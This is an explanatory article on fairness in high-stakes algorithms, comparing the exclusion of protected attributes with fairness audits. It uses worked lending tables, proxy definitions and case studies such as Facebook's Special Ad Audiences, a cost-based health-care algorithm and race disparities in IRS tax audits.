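# Fairness audits and the exclusion of protected attributes in high-stakes algorithms

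## What do exclusion and auditing each try to do?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or a visit from a welfare investigator. These models can discriminate, and the people who build and regulate them have two main ways to try to prevent this. The first is exclusion, which means withholding characteristics such as race and sex from the model. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness". The second is a fairness audit, which is a systematic test of how the system's decisions and errors differ between groups, and why, so that someone can change the system if the differences are unjustified.

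Suppose a woman applies online for a three-year personal loan. The lender's software collects facts about her, such as her income, debts and repayment history, which are the model's inputs. Developers built the model from the records of earlier borrowers, for whom the lender already knew the target, which is the outcome it wanted to predict. Here the target is whether the borrower defaulted. The model uses her inputs to compute a score, say 10%, that estimates her risk of default. The lender then makes its decision by comparing her score with a fixed threshold and declining her if the score is higher. Some lenders automate the whole process. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied a US platform where no human took part in approving or pricing loans.

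In the chapter *Classification* of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan write the ideal score as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with inputs x for whom the target Y comes true. If Y is defaulting on a loan, a score of 10% means that one in ten applicants with the same inputs will default, but not whether any one applicant will. The threshold for refusing a loan depends on what mistakes cost. If a lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even at a risk of 20%, because out of ten loans, the eight that are repaid earn as much as the two defaults lose.

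A model like this is a high-stakes system, one whose output affects access to work, credit, housing, health care, benefits or liberty. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The list varies by statute. US credit law protects marital status and receipt of public assistance, for example, but the main US employment statute covers neither, according to *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* in the same textbook. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute. For example, a postcode is a proxy for race in any racially segregated city.

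### Reading a table of decisions

Imagine that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a lender with a 20% threshold. The model gives only two scores, 10% and 40%, so the lender approves everyone with the lower score and declines everyone with the higher one.

| Score and decision | What the applicant does, or would have done | Decision was | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
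| 10%, approved | Repays | Correct | 72 | 45 |
| 10%, approved | Defaults | Wrong | 8 | 5 |
| 40%, declined | Repays | Wrong | 12 | 30 |
| 40%, declined | Defaults | Correct | 8 | 20 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. Here it is 16% in group A (8 + 8 defaulters) and 25% in group B (5 + 20).

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given decision. For approvals, it is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of about 0.63.

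The false positive rate is the share of people with a false outcome whom the model wrongly flags. Here, those people are the applicants who would have repaid. The lender turned away 12 of 84 in group A, or 14%, and 30 of 75 in group B, or 40%. "Positive" refers to the outcome the model predicts, which in lending is default. *Classification* warns that in hiring the positive outcome is usually the one the applicant wants, and that this difference often causes confusion.

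A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same actual rate of the outcome, whatever their group. Among applicants who scored 10%, 8 of 80 defaulted in group A and 5 of 50 in group B, which is 10% both times. Among those who scored 40%, the figures are 8 of 20 and 20 of 50, again identical. So the model is perfectly calibrated, and it also turns away creditworthy people in group B almost three times as often as in group A. (Which of these measures ought to count is a hard question with a literature of its own.)

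Real lenders have a harder time filling in such a table, because they never find out whether the people they declined would have repaid. A model could produce every number in the table without receiving anyone's group as an input, but the person who drew up the table had to know everyone's group.

### Two legal ideas of discrimination

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Courts usually ask what the decision-maker would have done if the attribute had been different and everything else the same. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even unintentionally.

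The second idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case about a company that had introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. According to *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Supreme Court held that the employment statute also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". A disparate impact claim now has three steps. The plaintiff first shows that selection rates differ substantially between groups. The employer can then offer a business justification. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that would serve the employer's purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

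In lending, creditworthiness is the only justification that courts have accepted, according to Coots and colleagues. The disparate impact doctrine is currently unsettled in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer credit, removed disparate impact from its credit discrimination rules effective July 21, 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). But Black, Bogen and colleagues note in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) that courts have consistently read the underlying statute to cover disparate impact, and the Bureau cannot rewrite the statute.

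European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2000), which covers race and ethnic origin, defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably, on those grounds, than another person in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. These terms match the American ones only loosely. For instance, intent is central to disparate treatment, but the directive's definition of direct discrimination does not mention it. The directive lets member states accept statistics as proof of indirect discrimination, so a table like the one above could be used as evidence.

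### The case for not looking

Exclusion aims to prevent disparate treatment. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, define exclusion strictly as keeping all protected attributes out of the decision-making process. If race is not an input, changing an applicant's race and nothing else in her file cannot change her score. This holds for every applicant, including those whose cases no auditor examines.

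The idea behind exclusion is a good one, and much older than machine learning. A decision-maker who cannot see race cannot act on it. Fifty years ago loan officers met applicants face to face and set terms at their own discretion, and lenders commonly required a woman to reapply for credit when she married, usually in her husband's name. The discrimination was evident without statistics, and the obvious remedy was to make lenders stop considering sex. Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021), in slides for a Stanford computer science course, trace the same idea to Chief Justice John Roberts, who said the way to end racial discrimination is to stop practising it.

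Exclusion is also practical. It takes little work and requires no sensitive records, and anyone with the list of inputs can check it. Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a set of course notes, calls this check the easiest to do and "the hardest to defend".

Excluding a protected attribute ensures fairness only if several other conditions hold. The remaining inputs must contain no usable trace of the attribute, since otherwise a model can treat groups differently through proxies. The target must mean the same thing for everyone. If a bank's staff recorded missed payments as defaults more quickly for some customers than for others, a model that predicted those records perfectly would reproduce that difference. The inputs must also mean the same thing for everyone, so that a man and a woman with identical files carry identical risks. These are factual claims about a particular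 system and its data, and a list of inputs cannot establish any of them.

Exclusion also rests on the moral premise that nobody has grounds to complain about unequal outcomes as long as identical files get identical answers. The table above will seem unremarkable to someone who accepts this premise, but not to someone who thinks the 30 creditworthy people declined in group B are owed an explanation.

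### What an audit adds

An auditor starts from the outcomes, where disparate impact shows up. For example, Coots and colleagues examined a lending platform whose model used neither race nor gender. For the audit, the platform estimated both from borrowers' names, and the researchers compared how much money the loans to each group had made. They reasoned that if a lender prices each loan correctly for its risk, loans to every group should earn roughly the same return.

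Across 79,251 loans from 2019, lending to women returned 9.1% a year and lending to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. This suggests that women were paying more than their risk warranted, and that Black borrowers were paying less. Seeking higher returns on riskier loans would have produced the opposite pattern, because men and Black borrowers had the higher losses and the lender's own profit targets for them were among the highest. Most people would not have guessed the direction of the race result, which is a reason to measure these differences.

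A disparity does not prove discrimination, though. Approval rates of 80% and 50% may reflect real differences in creditworthiness, and Coots and colleagues raise this objection to audits that stop at the impact ratio. In the invented table, the groups differ in base rates. An auditor who finds a gap has to work out what causes it, whether the lender can justify it, and whether another model would meet the lender's needs with a smaller gap.

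Exclusion also does not always correspond to disparate treatment, or auditing to disparate impact. A lender who wants to keep Black applicants out can drop race from the model and choose postcodes that have the same effect. Excluding race does not prevent this intentional discrimination, and the outcomes may be the only visible evidence of it. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes disparate impact doctrine as, in part, a way to "sniff out" well-hidden intent.

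### Using an attribute to decide and using it to test

Exclusion and auditing are compatible, even though one withholds a protected attribute and the other needs it, because people can use the attribute for different purposes. A lender uses race to make decisions when an applicant's race can change her score or terms. It uses race for testing when someone compares the model's results across races afterward, without changing any applicant's score.

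US credit regulation contains this distinction. According to guidance from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, a creditor generally may not ask about an applicant's race, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions for monitoring compliance and for a lender's tests of itself. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people in and around the lending industry and found that firms keep protected attributes and obvious proxies out of their models, and that many give the demographic data only to a separate team that tests the results. A hospital would be using neither exclusion nor auditing if it gave a model each patient's sex and never compared the model's errors for men and women.

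The distinction is less clear when developers use test results to design a model. Suppose a developer trains a thousand models without using race and then picks, from those that predict about equally well, the one with the smallest racial disparity. Race isn't used to calculate anyone's score, but it has helped determine which model is used. Some of the firms in the interviews were comfortable with this, while others thought demographic data should play no part in building a model. One institution gave its developers a tool that estimates the bias of a draft model without revealing anyone's race, but limited how often they could run it. It worried that a developer who ran the tool 150 times could use the results to reintroduce race into the model.

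## How can a model treat groups differently without seeing the protected attribute?

The institution that rationed its bias tool worried that developers would put race back into a model. Ordinary training can also do this, without anyone intending it, if the protected attribute carries information about the target beyond what the other inputs provide, and those inputs carry information about the attribute. A training algorithm picks up patterns that help it predict the target, so if knowing someone's group would help and the inputs partly reveal the group, the algorithm will tend to give weight to the inputs that reveal it.

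A standard identity in probability, the law of total expectation, makes this precise:

E[Y | x] = Σₐ E[Y | x, a] P(a | x)

As before, Y is the target and x is a person's inputs; a is a group. The left side is the average of Y among people with inputs x, which is what a well-trained blind model learns. On the right, E[Y | x, a] is the average among people with those inputs in group a, which is what the model would learn if it saw the attribute. P(a | x) is the share of people with inputs x who are in group a. The symbol Σₐ means summing over all groups.

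A blind score is a weighted average of the scores that a model with access to the attribute would give to each group. The weights are the probabilities that someone with these inputs belongs to each group. The model never has to calculate these probabilities separately. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes the inference as implicit in the prediction.

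Both conditions follow from the formula. If E[Y | x, a] is the same for every group, the weights make no difference, and the blind model gives the same scores as one that uses the attribute. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an example of this, where the permitted inputs fully determine the distribution of a customer's claims. If P(a | x) is the same for all inputs, everyone gets the same weights, and nobody's score rises or falls because of the group their inputs suggest.

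### A lender with two districts

Suppose a bank's loan officers used to approve 80% of applicants from group A and 40% of equally creditworthy applicants from group B. The bank trains a model to predict the officers' decisions. The model's only input is the district an applicant lives in, and it approves anyone with a score above 0.5.

| District | Group A | Group B | Past approvals | Score | Model's decision |
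|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 100 | 720 + 40 = 760 | 0.76 | Approve everyone |
| South | 200 | 800 | 160 + 320 = 480 | 0.48 | Decline everyone |

The formula gives the same scores. The score for North is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.76, and the score for South is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.48.

The model approves 900 of the 1,100 people in group A, or 82%, and 100 of the 900 in group B, or 11%. Its impact ratio is about 0.14, compared with 0.5 for the prejudiced officers, so the gap is much wider even though the model was never given anyone's group.

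The threshold widens the gap. If the bank had instead approved each applicant with a probability equal to their score, it would have approved 71% of group A and 51% of group B, a narrower gap than the officers'. District predicts group imperfectly, so the scores reflect the officers' prejudice in a weaker form. The threshold then turns a moderate difference in scores between the districts into approval for everyone in one and rejection for everyone in the other.

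Exclusion did achieve something here, because a model that saw the attribute would have scored group A at 0.8 and group B at 0.4, and would have approved everyone in group A and no one in group B. With the attribute excluded, the 200 people from group A who live in South also lose out, and the 100 people from group B who live in North do better than they did under the officers.

The effect requires both prejudiced officers and segregated districts. If the officers had approved 62% of both groups, both districts would score 0.62, however segregated they were. If the officers had been just as prejudiced but the districts had the same mix of groups, both districts would again score 0.62.

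### The Facebook experiment

A legal settlement gave researchers an unusual chance to test the effect of excluding protected attributes from a large working system. In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook over discrimination in housing ads. In a March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to change Lookalike Audiences, a tool that took an advertiser's source list of people, such as existing customers, and found other users who resembled them. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced it with Special Ad Audiences, which worked the same way but ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, interests and zip code. The original tool remained available for other ads, so anyone could compare the two.

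Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two tools in *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*. To measure gender skew, they drew seven lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, ranging from all women to all men. They gave each list to both tools, ran the same ad to each resulting audience, and used Facebook's report of who received it. They chose a neutral ad for Google's search engine because Facebook automatically detected housing, job and credit ads and would not have let them use the unmodified tool for those.

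Race was harder to measure because Facebook did not report it. The researchers used voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. They gave the tools source lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 White voters, then estimated how many people from two separate reference lists, of 900,000 Black and 900,000 White voters, were in each resulting audience. To do this, they excluded a reference list from an audience and saw how Facebook's estimate of the ad's daily reach changed. In their illustration, excluding the White reference list cuts an audience's reach from 397,000 to 360,000. The difference of 37,000 is 46% of the 81,000 people on that list whom Facebook could reach.

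| Source list | Measure | Lookalike (unmodified) | Special Ad (inputs removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | Women among people who got the ad | 96% | 91% |
| All men | Men among people who got the ad | Over 99% | Over 95% |
| All Black | Share of Black / White reference list in audience | 61% / 16% | 62% / 12% |
| All White | Share of Black / White reference list in audience | 17% / 42% | 10% / 36% |

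Removing the inputs reduced the gender skew by only a few percentage points, and for some of the seven lists the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The results for age were similar. The researchers used six lists, each from a single age bracket, and both tools produced audiences whose ages followed those of the people on the list. The largest change was for the list of people over 65, where removing the inputs lowered the audience's average age by up to six years.

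For race, removing the inputs did not reduce the skew, and audiences built from Black source lists became slightly more skewed. The race figures are weaker evidence than the gender figures because most people in the audiences were not on the voter lists, so their race is unknown. Sapiezynski and colleagues call the race results suggestive.

The researchers also posed as an employer looking for people like its current staff. They chose Facebook as the employer and generated possible company email addresses, about 11,000 of which matched real accounts. When they ran a job ad to the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of the people shown it were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Facebook reported at the time that 63% of its employees were men, so the audience was probably more skewed than the workforce it came from. The result comes from a single employer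 and may not hold for others.

Some of the skew came from Facebook's delivery algorithms, which decided who within an advertiser's chosen audience would see a particular ad. When the researchers used the same Special Ad audience for different ads, men made up 66% of the people shown an ad for artificial intelligence jobs and 28% of those shown one for supermarket jobs. Removing inputs from the tool that picks the audience does not correct this skew in delivery.

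In *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, Jinyan Zang repeated the race tests in January 2020 and January 2021, with a comparison sample that was half Black and half White. When the source list was all Black, Black voters made up 83% of the sample members in the Special Ad audience in 2020 and 76% in 2021. For White lists, White voters made up 83% in 2020 and 81% in 2021. The skew for Asian lists had mostly disappeared by 2021. Zang could not see inside the algorithm, but suggests where it might have found information about race. For example, racial groups tend to visit different websites, and Americans' friends are mostly of their own race.

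Special Ad Audiences no longer exists. The June 2022 settlement of a US Justice Department lawsuit required Meta, formerly Facebook, to stop using the tool for housing ads by the end of that year. In *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness*, Roy Austin (2022), Meta's vice president of civil rights, announced that the company would also retire it for job and credit ads.

Its replacement, the Variance Reduction System, compares the sex and estimated race of the people who see an ad with those of everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts bids in the ad auction to bring the two closer together. According to the Justice Department, the agreed targets included a gap of at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing ads, and by estimated race for 81.0%. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran pairs of identical ads with and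 without the system. They found that it narrows the gaps, but that advertisers pay more for each person they reach, so a fixed budget reaches fewer people.

### Why not just delete the proxies?

Facebook had already tried this, up to a point. Zip code, school and interests are proxies, and the audiences stayed skewed without them.

A combination of inputs can reveal the protected attribute. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives an example from a well-known set of German credit records. No woman in the data was both single and borrowing to buy a car, so a model that favors single people who want car loans favors men, even if it never receives anyone's sex.

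Weak proxies can also reveal someone's group when combined. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B answer yes to each of a set of yes-or-no inputs. Guessing someone's group from one input is right 60% of the time. If the inputs are unrelated within each group, going with the majority of nine is right 73% of the time, and with the majority of 99, about 98% of the time. An engineer who deleted every input that was more than 65% accurate on its own would delete none of them. Real inputs overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly than this, but large systems can have thousands of inputs.

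Deleting every variable that correlates with the protected attribute would also remove many legitimate predictors. Income differs between racial groups in many countries, and it also affects whether people of any race can repay a loan. Without income, repayment history and other predictors that correlate with race, a lender would have very little information for judging applicants.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a way to separate an input's role as a proxy from its legitimate role. The tester fits the model with and without the protected attribute and checks whether the estimated effects of the other inputs change. In the two-district example, living in North raises an applicant's score by 0.28 in the model that excludes group. This is the difference in approval rates between the groups (0.4) multiplied by the difference in group A's share of the two districts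 (0.7). The officers treated people in the same group alike wherever they lived, so district was purely a proxy, and its effect falls to zero once the model includes group. The effect of income would probably shrink but not vanish, so deleting income would also discard its legitimate part.

The tester needs to know people's groups to do any of this, and so do developers who want to remove only the proxy part. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes one method, which replaces P(a | x) in the formula with weights that are the same for everyone. If each weight were the group's share of all applicants, both districts would score 0.62.

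### What counts as using a proxy?

Almost any input correlates with a protected attribute to some degree, so a rule against proxies needs a narrower definition of "proxy". Michael Tschantz (2022) compares a range of definitions in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*. A basic distinction is between whether an input can reveal the attribute and whether the model actually uses that input. Tschantz notes that auditors who looked only at whether inputs can reveal the attribute could go "proxy fishing" and flag a great many of them as proxies.

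In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) define a model as having proxy use if some intermediate step in its calculation is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also causally influences the output. The step's result must predict the attribute, and the attribute must predict the result. If only the first were required, nearly every model would count as having proxy use, because a large enough set of inputs will together predict almost any attribute.

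Four rules that a bank might use in a city with two mostly White zip codes and two mostly Black ones illustrate how a model can treat groups differently without seeing the protected attribute.

| Rule | Do approval rates differ by race? | Proxy use? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve White applicants only | Yes | Yes (direct use) |
| Approve the two mostly White zip codes | Yes | Yes |
| Approve one mostly White and one mostly Black zip code, say the suburbs | No | No |
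| In White zip codes, approve people who are keen on a loan; in Black ones, approve people who aren't | No, if half of each group is keen | Yes |

The last two rows show how the definition differs from correlation. In the third, the bank uses zip codes, which could reveal race, but it divides them in a way that is unrelated to race. In the fourth, decisions have no correlation with race, so an audit that compared only approval rates would find nothing wrong. Yet the bank sorts applicants by race and, among Black applicants, makes offers to those who are unlikely to accept. An auditor has to examine the model's code to find the step that separates the two kinds of zip code.

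Real proxies are imperfect, so Datta and colleagues measure both parts of the definition on a scale. For a step X and an attribute Z, the strength of association is

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about X and Z together. The result is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the probability that a person's decision would change if the step's output came from another, randomly chosen person. A model has proxy use if both the result and the influence pass thresholds that someone has to choose.

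That choice can change the audit's result. In the two-district example, district has an influence of 0.5 but an association with group of only about 0.25. An auditor who set the association threshold at 0.5 would clear the model, even though guessing group from district would be right 85% of the time.

Datta and colleagues leave it to human judgement whether proxy use in this sense is acceptable in a given case, for example because of business necessity. They also prove that no definition based only on how a model's outputs depend on its inputs can meet four requirements that each seem reasonable, so their own definition depends on how the program is written.

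The German credit example shows why testing only a model's outputs can mislead. One model could reward single men who want car loans, and another could reward all single people who want car loans. Both would make the same decision for every real applicant in those records. But changing only the sex in a man's file could change the first model's decision and not the second's. This test, which a model always passes if it excludes the protected attribute, can therefore distinguish between two models that make the same decision about every actual person.

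Other definitions depend on why a model uses an input. One definition in Tschantz's survey counts proxy discrimination only when the input is useful to the model because of its link to the protected attribute. In the lender example, this definition would count the use of district as proxy discrimination, but not the use of income to the extent that income predicts repayment in its own right. Tschantz does not think any single definition is the correct one.

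### Race in medical images

An X-ray is a grid of pixels, so there is no list of inputs from which to delete the proxies. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image models to identify patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists cannot do. On chest X-rays, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

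The researchers mostly failed to explain how the models identified race. Body-mass index alone scored 0.55 at predicting race, and breast density in mammograms scored 0.61. The models could still identify race in X-rays filtered so heavily that people could no longer tell what the images showed. People can't remove the features that reveal race by hand without knowing what those features are.

These models had been trained to identify race, so the result shows that models can do so, but not whether a model trained to diagnose disease would use race. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that diagnostic models do use demographic information as a shortcut, and that models which encoded more of it tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. Technical corrections narrowed these differences on data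 similar to the training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to images from other hospitals.

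## Why does exclusion not repair a skewed target or skewed data?

Removing a protected attribute such as race from a model's inputs does not correct the records from which the model learns. Those records can be skewed because the target measures the wrong thing, because the people who recorded it were biased, or because some groups barely appear in them.

A label is the target's recorded value for one person. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) defines label bias as systematic error in measuring the outcome of interest. For example, a court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its records show only whom the police arrested. Random errors tend to cancel out over many records, but errors that run against one group remain, and a model with more data learns them more accurately.

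### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so software helps choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

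The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. The developer excluded race. The target was each patient's total medical cost in the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

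At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anemia than White patients with the same scores. Yet the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, patients' later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A fairness audit that checked only whether the model was calibrated for cost would have found little wrong.

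Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and child care, as well as distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how sick Black patients are.

Excluding race could not fix this, because the model could reproduce the gap without inferring anyone's race. People who had received less care had lower past costs, which predicted lower future costs. Adding race to the score would also have changed little, since Black and White patients with the same score had about the same costs.

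Changing the target made a large difference. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, all without race, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
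| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also identified fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the program partly to save money. The study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin.

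Doctors had the final say over enrollment, but they corrected very little of the skew. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, still without using race, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They then began developing a better measure of health for a future version of the product.

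Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later asked what a developer could do if cost were the only available target. They trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the hospital data. One used all the inputs, and the other left out past costs, race, sex and age. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and enrolled more Black patients, however many places the program had. Race was only one of the inputs they removed, so the result does not show what excluding race alone would have done.

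They also give a rule for when dropping an input helps. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded target, Z the input in question and X the other inputs. If Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs on average, Z pushes predictions of the true outcome in the wrong direction. (The proof assumes that the model's prediction is linear in Z.)

For example, suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. Offenses there are more likely to end in arrest, so this person has probably committed fewer of them. If neighborhood has little effect on behavior, they are also less likely to offend again. But a model trained on arrests gives them a higher score, because any new offense is more likely to lead to an arrest. Dropping neighborhood makes the model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime. However, developers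 usually can't observe the true outcome, so they have to rely on assumptions about how Z relates to it.

### Race-blind tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect data on taxpayers' race, but Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that Black taxpayers faced tax audits at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The result is a range because they had to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's name and neighborhood. They analyzed about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected about 780,000 for tax audits.

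In the study's main breakdown, about 70% of the gap came from differences in tax audit rates between Black and other claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit. This refundable credit supports low- and middle-income workers, and the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. Black claimants faced tax audits at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Only about a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and claimants of any race face more tax audits than other people.

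To explain this, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know what tax audits would have found on returns that the IRS did not select. The IRS also conducts tax audits on a random sample of returns for research, checking them almost line by line. The researchers used nearly 72,000 of these returns to simulate the IRS selecting claimants according to different objectives. Every simulation selected the same overall share of claimants, about 1.45%.

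| How the IRS selects claimants | Tax audit rate, Black claimants | Tax audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims, if the IRS knew them | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total of underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total, if the IRS knew it | 0.74% | 1.63% |

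Changing the objective from overclaimed credits to total underreported tax reverses the gap. The claimants who underreport the most tax are disproportionately non-Black, and they tend to have substantial business income but report so little of it that they seem to qualify for the credit. Large overclaims usually involve a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. The random tax audits found this error on an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. Family structure probably contributes, because the rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child.

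Overclaimed credits are a real form of noncompliance, so this target is not a poor measure in the way medical cost was. The IRS chose to prioritize them, though Congress does not require it. Because the selection process is confidential, the link between this policy and the racial gap is an inference, but a fairly strong one. Government documents describe the main program for selecting claimants as a search for ineligible credit claims, and the simulation with that objective comes close to the actual tax audit rates.

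Choosing total underreported tax as the objective would raise the total cost of tax audits of claimants almost tenfold. The share of selected returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and a tax audit of a claimant with such income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The extra underreporting found would be worth much more than the extra cost. In the short term, however, the IRS might not have enough trained staff and would probably have to conduct fewer tax audits of claimants.

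The objective explains only part of the gap. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed and by how much, the two rates would differ by 1.1 percentage points, but the actual difference was about 2. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that uneven data account for part of the remainder. The IRS uses birth certificates to help check whether a taxpayer can claim a child, and the father's details are missing more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns. Removing race from the inputs cannot fill in those details.

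### Labels recorded by biased people

When the target is a human judgement, such as a hiring decision or an interview score, the model can learn the prejudices of whoever made that judgement, as happened to the lender with two districts.

Suppose evaluators add an average of βₐ points to the scores of people in group a, regardless of anything else about them. If Y is the score a person deserves and Y′ is the score the evaluators record, then a blind model learns

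E[Y′ | x] = E[Y | x] + Σₐ βₐ P(a | x)

If the inputs reveal group perfectly, everyone receives the full bonus or penalty for their group.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested how close a realistic model comes to this extreme. They took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then added points to men's scores and subtracted points from women's. They trained models to predict the altered scores from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, without giving the models explicit information about gender.

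A model could still predict gender from the embeddings almost perfectly, scoring 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also used language models to write male and female versions of each application, with different names, pronouns and other cues. On average, the estimated probability that the applicant was male differed by 0.91 between the two versions. According to the formula, a model trained on these embeddings reproduces about 91% of the injected bias. If evaluators gave men one point too many and women one point too few, the model would reproduce about 1.8 points of the two-point gap.

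Even when trained on the original scores, the models rated the female version of an application about 0.6 points higher, although this estimate is uncertain. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings missed something that admissions officers valued and that is more common among women, so the models used signs of gender as a substitute. This is omitted-variable bias, and it can look just like label bias. An experimental Amazon hiring model penalized résumés containing the word "women's". Most people blamed prejudice in past hiring, but missing information about the candidates could have had the same effect. Correcting the labels would fix the prejudice but not the missing information.

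For biased labels, the study proposes replacing the embeddings with a rubric. Experts write several hundred criteria relevant to admission, such as grades in particular courses, and a language model scores each application on them. The resulting models reduced the disparities and selected better-qualified students. However, the test used artificial bias that depended only on gender, and real evaluators may have biases that also affect applicants' rubric scores.

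### Groups with too few examples

Training usually minimizes the average error across all records, so a group that makes up 5% of them has little influence on the model. For example, a test reading might mean a 60% chance of disease in group A but only 20% in group B. If 950 of the 1,000 patients with that reading are from group A, a model that excludes group membership gives all 1,000 a score of 58%, which is nearly right for group A but far too high for group B.

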